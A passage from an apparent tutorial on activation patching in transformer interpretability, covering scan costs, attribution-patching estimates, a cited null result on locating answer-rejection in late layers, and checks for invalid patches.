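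| | Close to the total effect | Confirm the parts on new prompts with random groups as controls. |

Step 4 adds no information when the last token is the same in both prompts. The fourth result in step 5 applies to models like the earlier example, where the answer needs (A or B) and (C or D).

For 144 heads, the two exact scans take 288 passes per prompt pair, and the joint patches add a few more. When there are too many components to scan exactly, gradient estimates can select the candidates. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend correcting the softmax for attention components and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

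A published null result shows where such a sequence can stop too early. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B to locate a difference between right and wrong answers in the late layers. The paper acknowledges that its null result can't distinguish a distributed mechanism from a localised one that the method missed. According to the paper, telling them apart would require patches across several consecutive layers, interventions on specific directions and resampled activations.

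The same study also shows why step 2 is needed. Earlier versions of its code failed silently, sometimes producing invalid numbers. In StableLM, the study treats recovery above 100% as a sign of an invalid patch. Such values are a good reason to check the code, but they can also be genuine. For example, the IOI circuit heads had a larger joint effect than all the heads together.
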